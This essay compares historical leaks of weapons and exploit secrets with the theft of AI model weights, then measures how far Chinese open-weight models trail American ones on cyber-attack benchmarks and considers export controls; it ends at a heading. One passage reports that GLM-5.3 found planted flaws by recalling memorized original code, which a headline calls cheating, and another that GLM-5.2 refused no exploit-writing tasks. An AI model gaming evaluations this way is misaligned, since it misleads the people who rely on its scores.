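Estimates of how much time spies saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly consistent. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of the time, says that Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov said in an interview that appears in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that spies had saved one or two years at most, and that Soviet industry still had to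 produce the explosives, reactors and plutonium. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a range of six months to two years. American officials had some reason to exaggerate the damage and Soviet scientists had some reason to play it down, so their agreement makes the estimates more credible, although later writers may be repeating earlier ones.

Stalin's full-scale atomic bomb programme took four years, from August 1945 to August 1949. If it would have taken four and a half to six years without the spies, they shortened it by between a ninth and a third. That is a large gain for very little money, but by the Soviets' own account, uranium captured in Germany and its neighbours after the war also saved at least a year. Stolen designs can also be wrong. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that did not work, and Soviet physicists spent years on a similar design before giving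 it up.

### A. Q. Khan's two careers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam in 1972. The firm was a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. Khan's job was narrow, but he knew German, and in 1974 he helped translate documents on Urenco's newest German centrifuges. India tested a nuclear device in May of that year, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. His employer moved him to less sensitive work in 1975 after Dutch officials became suspicious, but nobody arrested him. He left for Pakistan that December with knowledge of the designs and of the companies that made the parts.

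Khan's list of Urenco's suppliers may have been as useful as the centrifuge designs. He took charge of Pakistan's enrichment work in 1976, and his organisation bought components from many of those suppliers, since export rules at the time often covered complete centrifuges but not their parts. Even so, Pakistan did not produce bomb-grade uranium until the early 1980s. If Kemp is right that nearly every state can develop a basic centrifuge on its own, Khan brought the Pakistani bomb forward by some years but did not make it possible.

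Khan's network sold centrifuge drawings and parts to Iran in 1987 and later supplied North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings of a bomb. Iran did not run its first full cascade, a linked set of centrifuges, until 2006, partly for political reasons. Libya spent years and tens of millions of dollars but never got an enrichment plant working, and much of the equipment was still in crates when it gave up its programme at the end of 2003. It had bought designs and hardware but had few engineers who could make them work.

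In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court threw out the verdict on a procedural point. American and allied agencies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on television four months later, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. The harm went well beyond one country getting Urenco's designs, because Khan, who took them, became a supplier whom Urenco's three governments could not control.

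### The exploits that Peter Williams sold

Williams sold finished tools, which his customer could use without building a factory. According to Uren (2025), Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined one of the firms that became Trenchant, the part of the American defence company L3Harris that finds software flaws and writes exploits, and rose to become Trenchant's general manager. Trenchant's exploits were only for the American government and select allies.

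Between about 2022 and 2025, Williams took at least eight exploit components from his employer's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker, which Uren names as Operation Zero. The broker publicly offers exploits to buyers including the Russian government. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, Williams's written contracts provided for an initial payment and further payments for follow-on support. The support matters because a routine software update can stop an exploit from working.

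Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in federal court in Washington on 29 October 2025. On 24 February 2026, Judge AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and various luxuries, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. CyberScoop reports that the US Treasury also sanctioned the broker.

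Williams admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million. Prosecutors said he sold the tools for up to $4 million, about a ninth of that, so a buyer can bribe an insider for far less than the secret is worth. The wider damage is less certain because the prosecutors' announcements identify no victims, though they said the tools could have opened millions of devices and that the buyers had probably used them against many people. Unlike EternalBlue, an American exploit that leaked publicly in 2017, these tools went to a customer with good reason to keep them secret, so the makers of the affected software had less chance to learn of the flaws and fix them.

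### How the risk grows with the number of insiders

Each of these men was one of many people with access. Suppose n people have access to a secret and each has the same probability p of defecting in a given year. If their decisions are independent, they all stay loyal that year with probability (1-p)^n, so at least one defects with probability 1-(1-p)^n. Over t years the exponent becomes nt.

The values of p in the next table are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rate for AI companies. The middle row uses Dean's 1950 remark that about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb.

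| People with access | One year, p = 0.1% | Five years, p = 0.1% | Five years, p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 13.9% | 52.8% | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.3% | 39.3% |

If each insider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting each year, an organisation with 150 insiders is more likely than not to suffer a defection within five years. While the total risk is small, it is close to the number of insiders multiplied by each one's chance of defecting, so halving the number of people with access roughly halves it. Halving access does less when the risk is already large. For example, going from 1,000 people to 500 reduces the chance of at least one defection within a year only from 63% to 39%.

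People's decisions to defect are not independent. Fuchs and Hall had similar politics and saw the same weapon being developed. A scandal or a round of dismissals can make many employees disloyal at once, and a spy may recruit a friend. Suppose p is zero in nine years out of ten and 1% in the tenth. The average is still 0.1%, but because defections cluster, the chance of at least one among 150 people in a randomly chosen year falls from 13.9% to 7.8%. In the bad year the chance is 78%, and there may well be several defectors. A security team that has seen no trouble for nine years could easily conclude that it has solved the problem.

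The formula also treats everyone as equally dangerous, but a general manager like Williams has access to far more than a typical employee, and a foreign intelligence service chooses whom to approach. Defections also don't always transfer a complete capability. Libya, for example, paid for a transfer that turned out to be incomplete.

### What stolen model weights provide

An AI company can lose both its designs and its artefacts, such as model weights. Its designs are its training methods, including the code, the data recipes and the results of failed experiments. A follower who steals the weights doesn't have to train a model, which it would still have to do if it stole only the methods. This is particularly valuable to Chinese developers, who have far less computing power than the American companies.

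The thief needs hardware to run the model. Storing one terabyte of weights in memory takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model takes additional memory. Many companies, universities and criminal groups could obtain that many chips. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies to search for software flaws, takes far more. The thief may also lack the software that lets the model use other programs, and needs people who know how to operate the model.

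A stolen model stays as it was unless the thief can train it further, while the company goes on improving its own. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, stolen weights save the best of them roughly seven months, after which they would need to steal again. A small state or a terrorist group that could never have built such a model gains years. Stolen methods may stay useful to a rival developer for longer than stolen weights, because it can use them again in its next model. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that effective computing grows 13-fold a year, so a method that makes training three times as efficient is equivalent to about five months of that growth.

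Stealing the weights would also defeat the new defences against distillation, because anyone running the model on their own machines can read all of its reasoning and train another model on as much of it as they like.

In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it is likely to stop. The first level is likely to stop amateurs, the second professional hackers making a modest effort, and the third criminal gangs and insiders. The fourth is likely to stop ordinary operations by the most capable states, and the fifth those states' highest-priority operations. RAND thought that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would take years of work and help from national security agencies. The levels overlap because a state can also recruit an insider.

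### The cases at Google and OpenAI

The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he circulated a document saying "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about tacit knowledge, replicating the platform would be harder than he suggested.

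A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

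FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting private conversations. The case has not yet come to trial. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recording device in an executive conference room. They also say that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. OpenAI dismissed Alfozan but said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports.

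Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November and said there was "no spy story" at present, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. The defence expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers want a delay.

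Whatever the court decides about Alfozan, some of his former colleagues had worried about security for years. In a Reuters investigation carried by the Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI said staff had warned its leaders and board. Some of those staff thought management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Their main complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and does not hold its model weights in the shared code.

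In a letter, Representative Ro Khanna of California assumes that few thefts of model weights are known. RAND's count of one or two irreversible leaks is consistent with this, but there may be many more thefts that are not known. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a company that does notice may not disclose it. An outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and the public learned of it from the press the following year. Likewise, a count of known atomic spies in the summer of 1945 would have omitted both Fuchs and Hall.

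Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies had infiltrated the two companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article mentions no evidence, so his claim should count as an informed guess. The guess isn't absurd, since in a company of 5,000 people, the chance of at least one spy reaches 90% if each employee has about a one in 2,200 chance of being one. But most employees cannot access the model weights, so a spy at the company would not necessarily be able to steal a model.

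### What tight security costs

Security measures slow down research because researchers who cannot read each other's code repeat each other's mistakes, and engineers working on security are not building products. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A company that is months ahead might reasonably give up a few weeks of its lead to protect the rest, but its managers notice the delay immediately and may never learn that the measures prevented a theft.

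Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny. In July three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to help them get into some of OpenAI's internal systems, then told OpenAI what they had found. OpenAI thanked them and made changes. Employees who want to raise concerns are in a weaker position. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information (*FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, 2026). They replied in a public letter that such abrupt firings could discourage others from speaking up about safety. Even when a company has good reasons to enforce these rules, doing so can make staff afraid to report a dangerous model.

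Access to the weights is probably the easiest thing to restrict, because few researchers need the file itself to do their work. At the illustrative rate of 0.1% per person per year, cutting the number of people who can copy the file from 1,000 to 50 lowers the yearly risk of a leak from 63% to about 5%. The company can do this without dismissing or refusing to hire anyone.

Restrictions on hiring have greater drawbacks. Coxon wants mandatory background checks and possibly limits on employing foreign nationals, like those in the aerospace industry. Such limits would have kept Ding out of Google, but they would not have excluded Hall, who was born in New York, and Fuchs and Williams had both done secret work for allied governments. AI companies also recruit many of their best researchers from abroad, and those they turn away can work for someone else. In 1950 the American government withdrew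 the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, because it suspected him of being a communist. It let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the development of the country's first ballistic missiles.

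## How a lead is measured and its end is forecast

How much security is justified depends partly on how long a lead would otherwise last. The American government badly overestimated its lead in building the atomic bomb, which ended when the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. Some scientists expected a Soviet bomb much sooner. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the project's research, had told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that a country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953.

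Soviet physicists set off their first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, eight weeks after the CIA's report. The report's "earliest possible" date was about ten months too late, and its most probable date was almost four years too late. On 20 September, CIA analysts who hadn't yet heard about the test repeated both dates.

Groves's main mistake was about uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the known high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, and he believed the Soviets had little of their own. But a government that doesn't care about cost can use low-grade ore, and the Soviets got plenty of uranium from Central Asia, eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia. Groves also had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and he did not know that Fuchs and Hall had given the Soviets the bomb's design.

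The CIA knew very little about the Soviet project, so its analysts based their forecasts on how much uranium the Soviets could have obtained and how long the remaining steps ought to take. They did not know that a Soviet reactor had been making plutonium since the summer of 1948. Their forecast dates had hardly changed since October 1946, when the CIA gave a range of 1950 to 1953, which suggests that little new information was reaching them.

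Bush and Conant assumed that other countries' scientists were about as able as American ones and would need about as long to build a bomb. This worked better than forecasting from a shortage, but they may have been lucky, and one Soviet test is not enough to show which method is best. A forecast based on a shortage depends on the rival finding no substitute.

### How air sampling revealed the Soviet test

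The Soviet government did not announce its test. The American government found out because its air force had begun flying aircraft with paper filters that caught dust from the air. On 3 September, a filter on a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska was radioactive enough to set off an alert. The previous 111 alerts all had natural causes, but further flights found more of the same dust.

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium into lighter elements, many of which are radioactive and decay at different rates. Half of any quantity of molybdenum-99 decays in 2.75 days, while half of any quantity of barium-140 decays in 12.75 days. The ratio of molybdenum to barium therefore halves about every three and a half days. Chemists knew the ratio at the moment of an explosion, so they could calculate the age of the dust from the ratio they measured.

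The same method helped to rule out an accident at a reactor. A reactor produces these elements over months, so different pairs of elements would give different ages. The ages from the September dust agreed, and they pointed to the last days of August. The dust also contained plutonium, which showed what kind of bomb it was. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

The Americans learned from air sampling that their nuclear monopoly was over, but only after the Soviet test. Before then, they had no series of smaller Soviet successes from which to judge how fast the project was moving. AI developers release a new model every few months, so forecasters have much more evidence of their progress.

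### Calculating a capability lag

An evaluator measures a lag in AI by giving the same test to the follower's model and a series of older leading models. The evaluator then finds the earliest leading model that reached the follower's score and counts the time between the two models' release dates.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lead that frontier models have in cybersecurity over GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu (Z.ai) released on 16 June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and eight need an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model gets five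 attempts at each task.

On these tasks GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. The lag is therefore 131 days.

The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. On this test, the same model therefore lags by 204 days, or nearly seven months.

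AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models from January to September 2025. This estimate slightly understates the lag of the other model AISI tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models of its day at hacking. V4-Pro's lag on the range must therefore be more than seven months.

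A lag also grows between releases. A follower that is four months behind on the day it releases a model will be five months behind a month later unless it releases something better. If it releases a model every six months and is always four months behind on release day, its lag averages seven months and reaches ten just before each release.

Epoch AI accounts for this by calculating the lag for every day and averaging the results. For each day, it measures the time since the best American model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point on its index as equal. The average since 2023 is seven months, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

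Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 for open-weight models from any country. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Some of the best open-weight models in that period were American, which helps explain why the figure is lower than the one for Chinese models.

Epoch AI's rule for open-weight models is also more lenient. It resamples the test results many times and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher increases the measured lag from four months to six. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six months therefore seems a better estimate than four.

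### The American government's assessments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines many tests into one score for each model. It borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, in which each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-(θᵢ - δⱼ))).

CAISI chooses the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results. On its published scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so a 50% chance becomes 91%. The method can compare models that took partly different tests. But it assumes that a better model is more likely to solve every task, so it cannot represent a model that is good at short attacks and poor at long ones.

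CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which agrees with the results of AISI's short tasks. Its general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in cyber skills and six months behind overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GLM-5.2 on most of the general tests, but CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model would solve 32% of the difficult security puzzles, compared with 39% for GLM-5.2 and 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

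Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. In Moonshot's own published results, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* But the two governments' joint test was less favorable. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

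The same assessment used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never made the target run the attacker's own code, the most serious result, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lead in months.

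Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to work on its safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The announcement date is the right one for judging what Zhipu could build, while the date the weights were released is the right one for judging when outsiders could run the model without Zhipu's controls. On its page for *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu attributes the whole improvement to post-training, since the base model is the same as GLM-5.2's, and claims more than double GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put GLM-5.3 around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

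### Irregular's tests of long attacks

Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, has a set of scenarios in which a model must plan an attack in several dependent stages and recover from failures. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 completed none of them, though it often got through the first stage. Its technical skill on short tasks was comparable to that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but both did better on the long scenarios.

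In October 2026 Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times compares this with GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten in a separate, different assessment. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been about eight months behind on long attacks, twice the American government's estimate. This figure is rough because a similar progression does not mean equal scores.

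Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used the original code, which it had memorized in training. A model that has memorized the correct version can spot the change by comparison, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it is unclear how much it distorts the measured lag.

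### Why the figures differ

The next table collects the results for GLM-5.2, including two from sources not yet mentioned. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines many general tests. Zhipu's claim is about coding, and CAISI quotes it to dispute it.

| Test | Closest American model | Its release | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
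| Zhipu's own claim, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | April 2026 or later | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI's network range | Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6.7 months |
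| Irregular's long scenarios | Worse than GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | More than 6.1 months |

Part of the spread arises because developers can train their models on questions similar to those in public benchmarks, or because the answers may end up in the training data. CAISI checked Zhipu's claim with a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. A May 2026 analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle, which the company blog Kimchi summarises, found that across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

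Easy tests also make the lag look shorter. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, although Opus 4.8 was comfortably better at writing exploits. Both science scores were too near the top of the scale for the test to distinguish them. Similarly, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. This can be true while GLM-5.2 is still more than six months behind at carrying out a long attack.

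Long tests are probably more informative about serious attacks, but there are few of them, and each run is expensive. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, while two of the best American models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, and six successes with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of a difference because it also counts progress in failed runs.

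Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lost 5 to 10% on mathematics tests without a special prompt from Zhipu. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them. It also gave every model the same amount of text, not the same amount of money. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. If failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, the extra attempts make up for some of the lag.

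All these figures exclude unreleased models, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for models that American companies hold back would raise GLM-5.2's cyber lag from four months to six. A Chinese company could also hold back a finished model, as Zhipu did for two weeks, which would offset part of that increase.

The correction is useful for comparing what the two countries can build, but an American model that nobody outside the company can use is no help to a criminal. The released American models are also less helpful to criminals than their scores suggest, because CAISI tested them with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off. GLM-5.2, as released, refused none of the exploit-writing tasks. For hacking, at least, the gap between what a stranger can get from an open model and from a closed one is therefore smaller than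 the measured lag.

### Testing the claim of nine months

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) starts its nine-month forecast from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It assumes that the curbs on chip rentals and the new defences against distillation will widen that gap. Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips.

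This is a conditional forecast, not yet a measurement. Its estimate of the follower's speed is based on shortages of inputs, as Groves's was, and could be wrong in the same way if Chinese developers find substitutes. The mechanism is still plausible. For example, if Zhipu releases its next model three months late, its lag just before that release will be three months longer than it would have been.

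The article's most direct evidence is the Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so these scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Converting the 18-point gap into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 47 on the new version. The gap is also widest just after the leader releases a model.

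Comparing similar measurements over time gives a better test. The American government estimated the cyber lag at about four months for both GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. For general ability, CAISI's comparison implies a lag of six months for GLM-5.2, while Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Different organisations produced these two general figures, so the small difference between them means very little. Neither pair of estimates clearly shows the lag growing.

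GLM-5.3 came out before most of the new restrictions could have had much effect, so it cannot show whether they are working. A nine-month lag would also not be new, since yaroslavvb finds that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index reached 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell to as little as 2.2. A convincing case for a lasting change would require two or three successive Chinese models to be further behind at release on unchanged private tests, and as of December 2026 that evidence does not exist.

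### Turning a lag into a forecast

The simplest forecast adds the lag to the leading model's release date. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months implied an open-weight equivalent between August and November. GLM-5.3 arrived in August, and Anthropic's tests found it nearly as good as Mythos Preview at one kind of exploit writing. The forecast was about right for that skill, although AISI had warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. GLM-5.3 was still far behind the best American models on Irregular's long scenarios.

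OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. An open-weight model of similar ability would appear in January 2027 if the lag is four months, or in June if it is nine. June may well be closer for long attacks. But a hospital or bank that plans for June will have unrepaired software if the model arrives earlier, whereas planning for January risks only doing the work sooner than necessary.

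## What export and access controls achieve as the lead shrinks

An access control delays a buyer only until the buyer finds a comparable source. If a freely downloadable equivalent of GPT-6 Astra appears in the first half of 2027, a rule that bars foreigners from using Astra will stop mattering at about the same time. If followers are six months behind and a government restricts a model two months after its release, the restriction delays access to comparable capabilities by four months at best. It has no effect on people who would never have used the model.

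The harm from a control starts at once and may last longer than the delay it causes. The controlling country's companies lose sales, and the customers they turn away learn to use something else. Its government loses influence over those customers and sees much less of what they are doing. Some of them are defenders, such as a foreign hospital that wanted to use the model to find flaws in its own software. As the lead shrinks, the delay gets shorter but the harm stays roughly the same, so at some point the control does more harm than good.

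### The test in American law

American export law has a procedure for determining when foreign supply makes a control ineffective. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four criteria. The item must be available in fact to the country concerned, meaning the country makes it or can get it from a third country. It must come from a source outside American jurisdiction. There must be enough of it to make the American control ineffective. Its quality must be comparable to that of the controlled item, judged by factors such as function, performance and service life.

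An exporter denied a licence on national security grounds has 90 days to claim foreign availability, with evidence such as catalogues, sales receipts or photographs. The Secretary of Commerce then has four months from the start of the assessment to decide. If the Secretary agrees, the government must grant the licence or lift the control, unless it has a foreign policy reason to refuse or the President overrides the finding. An override lasts six months, and the President can extend it by up to twelve more. During that time the government must negotiate with the other supplier's government to cut off the supply, and the control ends if the negotiations fail.

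This design is sensible because it makes the leader either bring its competitors into the control or give it up. It doesn't seem to be used much. The Bureau of Industry and Security's paperwork notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, estimated that there would be two respondents, each spending about 255 hours. The regulation still cites a law that Congress largely replaced in 2018, and its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, which joined NATO in 2004.

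The criteria are still useful for thinking about AI. An open-weight Chinese model easily meets three of them. Anyone can download it, it comes from outside American jurisdiction, and one upload supplies the whole world, although users still need chips to run it. Whether it meets the remaining criterion, quality, depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but not on long attacks, so an official would have to decide which of these the control is meant to address.

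The timetable is a worse problem, because the British estimate put open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber skills. A four-month assessment could therefore last for most or all of the lead it was assessing, and an 18-month presidential override would outlast the lead by about a year.

### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 the American government kept most encryption on its Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which had no deadline and did not have to consider whether similar products were available abroad. No court could review its decisions. The government mainly wanted to protect its ability to read foreign messages.

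From 1992, companies could fairly easily export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper has to try. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how quickly 40-bit keys became inadequate. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January an MIT student did the same with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which could have tried every key in 15 days. Trying every 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), would have taken that machine about 2,700 years.

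The council's committee, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. People mostly use whatever encryption comes with their software. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose programs. Foreign companies sold separate encryption products, but these were less convenient and often badly designed. The manual for one British product recommended a single master key for an entire organisation. American products were not reliably better. An amateur reviewer opened files protected by four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

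It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. The National Research Council pointed out that few Americans used encryption either, though no law stopped them. The major powers, whose messages American intelligence presumably most wanted to read, had their own ciphers. So the controls worked better against people who cared little about encryption than against governments that cared a lot.

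Export controls on encryption also weakened security in the United States. Netscape sold a version of its web browser with strong encryption in American shops but had to put a weak version on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans downloaded the weak version because it was easier to get. Microsoft planned to ship its Windows NT 4 system everywhere with 40-bit encryption, which domestic customers could replace with something stronger if they took the trouble.

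The National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them. Companies would be able to export 56-bit DES easily if they gave the government their full technical specifications. If the controls stayed as they were, the committee feared, customers would turn to foreign suppliers, and the United States would lose both the business and its knowledge of what encryption the world was using. The committee expected encryption to spread in the long run whatever the government did, and thought the remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. They had less time than the 2,700-year figure implies, because in July 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours.

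At the end of 1996 the US government moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Exporters of such goods can normally ask for a review of foreign availability, but the regulation exempts encryption from mandatory reviews, which suggests that officials expected a review to find comparable products abroad. For a time the government also favoured products that let someone recover the user's key. Foreign competitors used this to tell customers that all American encryption had a back door.

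### The 1999 count and the retreat of January 2000

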